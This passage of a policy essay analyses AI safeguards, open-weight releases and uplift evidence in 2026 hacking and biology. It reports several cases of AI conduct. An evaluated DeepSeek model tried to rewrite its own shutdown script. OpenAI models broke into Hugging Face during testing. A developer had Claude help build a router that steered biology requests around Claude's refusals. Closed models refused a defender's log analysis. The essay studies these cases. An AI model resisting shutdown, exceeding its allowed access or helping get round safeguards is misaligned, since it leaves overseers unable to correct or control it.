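Under this programme, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July. Twelve days later it reported a way to run code on a server through the memory flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation then made a fix its top priority.

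The fix took another ten weeks. On 20 October, shortly before the developers planned to release it, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) gives the foundation's account of what happened next. Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack, which helped others to work on their own versions. Early the next morning, the software company Chainguard broke the agreed silence by publishing software containing the fix, which attackers could study while most PHP users still had no patch. The developers released the patches a day ahead of schedule. By then, companies and governments were taking hundreds of websites offline.

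The expected wave of attacks didn't follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this partly to the months of confidential preparation, during which the largest web hosts received the fix, and partly to luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. Krazit, however, thinks the process broke down when it mattered most.

Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. Yet InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out. Both accounts can be true, because Calif had reported the flaws in August. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Attackers had caught up with the auditors by October only if they found the flaws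 themselves.

Restricted access probably helped here. Calif reported the memory flaw the same month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If OpenAI had sold its best hacking models without safeguards since June, an attacker could have found the same method and used it for ten weeks while PHP's developers worked on a fix. But the restriction didn't help in the two years before that, when the developers knew about part of the problem and couldn't agree on what to do.

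It also can't help with servers that nobody updates. Greig cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. The developers no longer support versions older than 8.2, and a scan found that at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP use unsupported versions. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that the developers had patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from the incomplete October fix.

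### What closed models refused to do for Hugging Face

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Hugging Face's security team didn't yet know who was responsible and wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

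According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent parts of the log to leading closed models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

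The team wanted an explanation of code that someone had already used against it, not new attack code. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". An attacker who wanted to learn from someone else's methods could send the same log.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. It had probably lost little time on the closed models, though the exact amount is unknown. Using its own servers also kept the passwords and other credentials in the log within the company, which no closed service could have done.

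GLM-5.2 is much worse than the closed models at building attacks, but it was evidently good enough to sort through a log. Its relative effectiveness, *r*, was therefore high for this task, which here helped a defender. Open-weight models reduce both the harm a safeguard prevents and the burden it places on legitimate users. But Hugging Face has plenty of computing power and people who run models for a living. A small company under attack would find it much harder to set up a model that needs eight high-end chips.

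Others drew stronger conclusions from the episode. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or their accounts flagged. His business depends on open models. David Sacks wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also pointed to 15 critical flaws that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Hugging Face was milder in its own disclosure, writing that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

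### Verified access for security professionals

AI companies can avoid some of these refusals by finding out who is asking. By May 2026 Anthropic had begun its Cyber Verification Program, which lifts certain safeguards for professionals who look for flaws or test their clients' defences. On 6 October it replaced this with a larger programme with three tiers of access, all of which include its most capable models. The organisations in Glasswing will move into one of these tiers. In April Anthropic had picked most of the defenders who could use Mythos, but any qualifying professional has been able to apply since October.

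OpenAI restricts its specialised hacking models in a similar way. The PHP Foundation uses one of OpenAI's tools, Daybreak Red, to check whether reported flaws are real and whether attacks on them work. This helps because AI has also increased the number of bad reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

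The PHP audit is the clearest sign that restricted access can produce something defenders need. Nobody seems to have measured the wider effect, such as how much faster verified professionals work or how many legitimate requests the companies still refuse. Without such figures, it's impossible to tell whether verified access has removed most of the problem Hugging Face complained about or only a little of it.

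Verified access can't fully solve this problem for defenders. A company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night can't wait for someone to approve its application, so it has to apply in advance, and many companies won't think to do that. Verified users also have to send their data to the AI company, whereas Hugging Face was glad to keep its credentials on its own systems.

Defenders can also lose access. The June export order cut off legitimate users worldwide without warning, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. A foreign bank that relied on Mythos 5 for its defences would have had good reason to keep even a worse open-weight model in reserve.

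Verified accounts may also attract thieves. Hackers already use stolen keys to get into ordinary Claude accounts, and a key with fewer safeguards would be worth more to them. The company could cancel a stolen key, but it would first have to notice the theft among customers whose normal work looks like hacking.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In the weeks after the breach, the argument over safeguards became one about open-weight models in general. Kimi K3 had just come out, and American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon.

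The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because outsiders can't see how they fail and, if a few companies control them, each company becomes a "single point of failure". It says open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

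Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later, it published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He also thought a ban wouldn't achieve its purpose, because people who use models for cyberattacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

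Amodei asked for three other things: tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. The tests would cover dangerous hacking and biological abilities and signs that a model might act against its users' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

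He doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was particularly worried about biology. For hacking, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hugging Face's defenders benefited from a model they could run without anyone's permission. But maintainers patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and while so few are patched, a tool that finds flaws for everyone is likely to help attackers in the short run. The balance could change once maintainers have worked through the old flaws and developers use the same models to catch new ones before release.

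Critics suspected a commercial motive. Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that he also accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

Anthropic would profit from some restrictions on open models, and Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. Even a test that applied equally to every developer could favour closed models. If a closed model proves dangerously good at hacking, its developer can add filters and monitoring and then sell it. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either safeguard, so it may have to weaken the model or withhold it. That would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but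 the advantage would come from a real difference in risk.

The accusation fits other facts less well. Amodei opposed the ban, which would have helped Anthropic's business more directly than testing would. OpenAI and Google have as much to lose from free competitors, yet both signed the letter, although Axios notes that they first abstained. The signatories had their own interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people need to run open models. Motives on either side are a poor guide to whether testing would reduce harm.

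The practical difficulty is getting China to take part. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this includes even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks the Party might take part, at least to prevent biological weapons, because that would be in China's own interest. Without such an agreement, Western governments can test a Chinese open-weight model only after anyone can download it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

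## Biological weapons, where a few users matter most

A software company can patch a flaw within weeks, but protecting people from a new virus takes far longer. Very few people would attempt a biological attack, but a single success could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The value of those safeguards depends on how much help the few people determined to attempt an attack could get from another model.

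### Why the average substitution rate misleads

Suppose a chatbot refuses dangerous questions about viruses from 10,000 people. All but ten are just curious, and 5% of the curious people switch to another model. The other ten have a plan, and all of them switch. The average *s* is about 5%, which makes the safeguard look very effective, but *s* is 100% for the people who might do harm.

For those ten, the outcome depends on *b* and *r*, but even a small reduction in risk can save many lives. If an attack would kill a million people and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, cutting that chance by a tenth saves 1,000 lives a year on average. A model release that raises the chance by a tenth would lead to 1,000 more deaths a year on average.

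### What open-weight models know about biology

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they retrained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability beyond what other open-weight models already offered. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

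Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026 the developer Reflection AI compared its open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. The table shows the best result on each of four biology tests in the report, next to a reference score for human experts.

| What the test covers | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
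| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. GLM-5.2 had also come close to the best closed models on graduate-level science questions, so *r* is probably near 1 for answering questions. These tests are much less informative about *r* for guiding someone through months of experiments.

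Anthropic writes that its 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its newest models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out a few months after Sonnet 4.5, so the best open-weight models may no longer be well below that level either.

Reflection AI concluded that Beam added no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. It used Kimi K3 as the baseline in a 20-person trial of attack planning, whereas OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with the much weaker open-weight models of 2025. Both companies may have been right about their own releases, but the standard had become far more permissive in 15 months.

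### Which models refuse

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on, as they are for the public, so the test compared complete services with a model file alone. CAISI scored how readily the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

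Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI still calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can remove the refusals altogether.

Reflection AI tested 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. No other model refused more than 35.9%. That group includes all eight Chinese models and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, so low refusal rates aren't limited to Chinese models.

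Refusing more often had little effect on legitimate users in this test. Beam answered 97.2% of 144 harmless biology questions, compared with 97.7–100% for the other models. However, Beam also had the highest score on the pathogen test, and anyone who removes its refusals gets all of that knowledge.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

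The nonprofit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants spent eight weeks working without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI or to only the internet. The AI companies' safety filters were off, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

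Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain that difference. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

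Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and another with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better. The second appears to be the Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Neither trial was large enough to settle whether AI helps.

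AI made far more difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study with 57 participants, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

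### Why the laboratory result may not last

The Active Site trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists surveyed were also too optimistic, with forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

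The models also caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task. The task began with choosing materials and a method, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main problem.

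But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people tried something that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was perhaps 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The rate for an average novice may have been lower, since people who chose the right materials could also have been better in the laboratory.

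Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. Since the trial, *r* has changed too. Participants used closed models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and anyone can now download an open-weight model that is probably better than either. A trial with current models could show a larger effect, and much of that help would be available without safeguards.

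### What Anthropic's refusals and bans achieved

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Similar research can also lead to vaccines and drugs, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

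The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models, and tested that requests Claude would refuse never reached it. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the purpose as avoiding excessive refusals.

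For these requests *s* was 1, and switching took the scientists no effort. Anthropic doesn't report how good the other models' answers were, so *r* is unknown. It also doesn't name the models, which could have been closed American ones. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

The safeguards worked better in the second case. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these two models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

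By then the researcher could have downloaded a stronger open-weight model. So even a trained scientist with a strong interest in the work may settle for a poor substitute, although Anthropic couldn't see whether this researcher also used other companies' models.

In the other three cases, Claude helped with little or no obstruction. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, and one of them told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, not to stop experts from developing new compounds, so *b* was close to zero for this work.

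Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its best biological capabilities only to users it has verified. Logs remain useful even when refusals fail. A 30-day search for activity by institutions of hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic shared what it learned about the virus platform with governments and other AI companies. But the platform also accessed Claude through a service that kept no records, which hides activity almost as well as a private copy would.

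Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked requests that no law required it to block. A competitor that accepts the requests Claude refuses may therefore not be breaking any rule.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, published during the argument over open weights, Amodei wrote that biology may heavily favour attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would then need years to respond, even if everything went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. AI may design a vaccine faster, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to entire populations.

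Amodei worries that giving everyone the same model wouldn't protect the public, because attackers could use it sooner than defenders could.

The usual reply is that an attacker also needs laboratory skill and materials, which a chatbot can't supply. The Active Site trial supports this. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies they needed. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and avoid attention.

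*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as an obstacle to misuse. It distinguishes basic skills, which a person can learn in days or weeks, from the judgment needed to solve unfamiliar problems, which takes years to develop. In its view, the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. Many people already have them, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone.

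The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, more than the researchers had expected. But the whole sequence was much harder, and most participants couldn't complete it in eight weeks with full access to a laboratory. Inexperience still seems to be a substantial obstacle, though less of one for someone with more time.

Attackers also have to obtain materials, and no AI safeguard affects this step. Governments can make it harder, whichever AI model an attacker uses, by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Gounder argues that the current screening has gaps.

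If a lack of skill and materials stops nearly all novices today, refusing to help them prevents little harm. But the scientists in Anthropic's cases already had laboratories and training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting to design trials that measure how much AI helps experts, though these trials will be harder to run. The author, who helped run the Active Site trial, also advises AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Open-weight developers have the most reason to follow that advice, since they can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

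### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals leaves its dangerous knowledge intact. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard still works after someone downloads the model, because the model has little dangerous knowledge to expose.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the effect of removing text about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses before training. The resulting models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of text.

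"Unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge a model has already acquired, is much less durable. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. They consider filtering more robust, but describe safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

Studies from 2026 are encouraging too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. Filtering also reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models. The largest model in those comparisons had five billion parameters, while Beam has about 500 billion, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at the size that matters most.

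Retraining on 300 million tokens is also a modest attack, since Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion, about 80,000 times as many. A state laboratory could collect the missing material and train on far more of it than the researchers did. Filtering should therefore stop novices more reliably than well-funded groups, although those groups would still have to do expensive work that removing a model's refusals doesn't require.

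A user can give a filtered model scientific papers to read or let it search the web. The model may then explain material it never saw in training, though a novice would first have to know what to look for. Developers also can't be sure they have found every dangerous passage in the enormous collections of text used for training.

Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. Their developers chose this safeguard before anyone had tested how well it resists retraining in such models.

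Filtering is less attractive to companies that compete on general ability, because a model that knows less virology is less useful to vaccine researchers. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text, but plans to add filters for particular harms only in later models. One alternative to filtering can produce two versions of a model, one with the sensitive knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as another promising way to make open-weight models safer.

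Filtering also can't affect GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the other capable models people have already downloaded. It can only keep future open-weight models from offering more help than these do.

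## How developers respond to each other's safeguards

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, used this kind of filtering against hacking in October 2026. Z.ai and DeepSeek also announced limits on their open-weight models in the second half of the year. If such limits spread and work, *r* falls and every closed developer's safeguards prevent more harm. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if competitors have none.

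### From written promises to a two-week delay

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous weaknesses. Zhipu and Western companies had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Chinese models were improving quickly at the time. DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

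The promises had little visible effect at first. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its AI Safety Index, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The index depends partly on what companies publish, so it may have penalised Chinese developers for publishing little. But a year later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 still built attacks for CAISI's testers without refusing once.

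Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August 2026 but holding back the weights until 28 August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". According to Yang (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wanted to limit how useful the model was for attacks while keeping it useful to defenders. Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime, and subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the hosted version from the first day. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier delay that a Chinese developer had publicly attributed to safety concerns.

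A two-week delay adds only about an eighth to a four-month lag behind the closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make organisations register before using the strongest hacking models. Z.ai can't do the same after publishing the weights, which the company has acknowledged, according to Axios.

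It is also unclear what Z.ai did with the time. The model card gives results for 16 capability tests but no safety tests, and Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. The licence adds very little protection. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service, so the requirement does not cover a criminal using a private copy.

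### Less hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the text it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on and from the simulated environments in which the model practised, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, while a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%.

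That is a modest reduction, probably because hacking draws so heavily on ordinary programming skill. It may matter more for long attacks. The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row, and any failure ended it, a model that succeeded 90.5% of the time on each would complete 37% of attacks, while one that succeeded 81% of the time would complete 12%. (The test's score may not work as a success rate of this kind, so the figures only illustrate the direction.)

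Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, so people who download it will get a better hacking model, though a worse one than Moonshot could have released. The release raises *r* for other companies' safeguards, but by less than an unfiltered model would have.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is relative to what competitors have built, so Moonshot could keep it and still publish a more dangerous model every few months, as long as another developer had an even more dangerous one.

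### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek wrote the same kind of comparison into a formal policy and published a 12-page summary on 3 December 2026. The company will now approve its hosted service and its downloads separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It could therefore sell access to a model without ever publishing the weights.

DeepSeek first tests a new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation such as mass persuasion, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. In each area, according to Cheng (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards would make the risk acceptable. If DeepSeek wants to publish the weights, the testers also examine the model with the server's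 filters off.

In a November evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek, Concordia AI found that the company's V4-Pro model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them. A developer that tested only its hosted service would have missed more than two thirds of this behaviour.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of competitors, the strongest models anyone can download and the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the company compares them separately in each area rather than using an overall ranking. A model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking.

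| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard procedure |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release and the ethics committee's approval |
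| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek has decided not to accept. In a red-line analysis, staff estimate how far below that level the model would remain with its safeguards in place. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours filtering the training data over running filters on a server. Its risk estimates have to cover how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, how much the release would add to existing risk, and how much it would contribute to the accumulated total. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't proceed.

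A lot depends on DeepSeek's internal judgment. The company sets no numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, all from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says the committee can invite outside experts, but doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek does require its safety testers to be independent of the teams that manage releases, and future model cards will have to explain why the company thought publication was justified.

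The policy is only days old, so DeepSeek has yet to face a decision in which following it would be expensive.

### What Beijing wants from open models

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Since it hadn't done so by August 2026, Webster inferred that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He also says China benefits from open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of American competitors.

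There is also a diplomatic benefit. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government may nevertheless introduce "tiered governance" to manage the security risks. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had contributed substantially to the rise of Chinese open models, but saw no guarantee that the support would continue.

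Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to act once dissidents start to use open models, though outsiders often assume it will. Webster's reason is that anyone who tried to reach a large audience in China would still have to get through identity checks and surveillance. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

He considers a cyberattack a more plausible trigger. An attack using a Chinese model could damage Chinese systems, or harm China's reputation if it happened elsewhere. But he points out that Chinese systems were already vulnerable to hostile states. A new open model helps only attackers who already have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lack only a better model. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm officials, who could then require filtered training data instead of banning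 open releases.

Officials may also believe they have time. If Chinese models are about six months behind, American developers should encounter any extraordinary danger first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This would work for a danger that an American company finds in testing, but less well for one that appears only after thousands of people have spent months experimenting with a downloaded model.

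Two months after Webster's article, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, which fits Webster's view that Beijing would act to protect its own security.

The effect on open-weight models depends on whether publishing a general-purpose model counts as exporting such a tool. GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate, since Z.ai advertises its models' ability to find flaws and claims they have found more than 2,400. A broad reading could restrict the best Chinese hacking models more than any company's policy has. But the measures were still open for public comment in late October, and a narrow reading would not cover these models.

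### Whether Western safeguards caused the change

Some of the resemblance between DeepSeek's policy and Western practice is too close to be a coincidence. The policy covers "systemic risk", a term used in the EU's AI Act. Its four risk areas also match the four that the EU's code of practice singles out, except that the code adds nuclear and radiological weapons. DeepSeek took its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the ideas may have arrived through Chinese safety researchers. Either way, EU rules seem to have had a small influence on the policy's wording, though not yet on what the company releases.

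Z.ai's decision to let security partners test GLM-5.3 first also resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began four months earlier. Western researchers had tested and published the method of filtering training data.

Borrowing a method doesn't explain why a company decided to use it, though. Z.ai attributed its decision to unexpected growth in its model's hacking ability, which might have worried the company whatever Anthropic had done. Moonshot's curbs came about a week after the draft export controls were published. It could hardly have filtered the data and trained the model in that time, so the published draft wasn't the cause, although the company may have known beforehand what the government was planning.

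American pressure was also building. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which would have restricted its imports, and issuing an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In October, the US government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek. A company under this pressure has a good reason to show that it takes hacking seriously. Trump and Xi also met twice, in China in May and at the White House in September, but Moonshot and DeepSeek don't mention those talks in the reasons they have given.

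Commercial interests help explain the form of the new limits. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst, Chan, argues that American chip controls make open releases more attractive to Chinese developers. A company without enough chips to serve every customer can still gain influence if other people run its model. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that a free model is also a form of publicity for a little-known developer, though an expensive one. All three companies chose limits that let them keep publishing weights. They copied the Western practices that suited their business, but not the central one, keeping the weights private.

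The same interests can lead a company to close a model. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a paid service. Webster thinks the most likely reason was that Alibaba wanted customers for its large cloud business. Alibaba went back to publishing its best weights with Qwen 3.8, while asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. So if DeepSeek someday keeps an L3 model to itself, its reasons could be safety, commercial interest or both.

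Comparing biology with hacking helps separate imitation from the other causes. Leading American companies have had special safeguards against biological misuse since 2025, so Chinese developers had more time to copy those than to copy the limits on hacking models. Yet the Chinese models in Reflection AI's tests refused only a minority of high-risk biology requests. Chinese developers acted first on hacking, where the Chinese and American governments were both applying pressure and the models had just improved sharply. This suggests that Chinese developers took methods and vocabulary from Western safeguards, but that their motive came largely from elsewhere. However, this is only one comparison, and Nvidia's American model refused just as rarely.

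### Promises that depend on competitors

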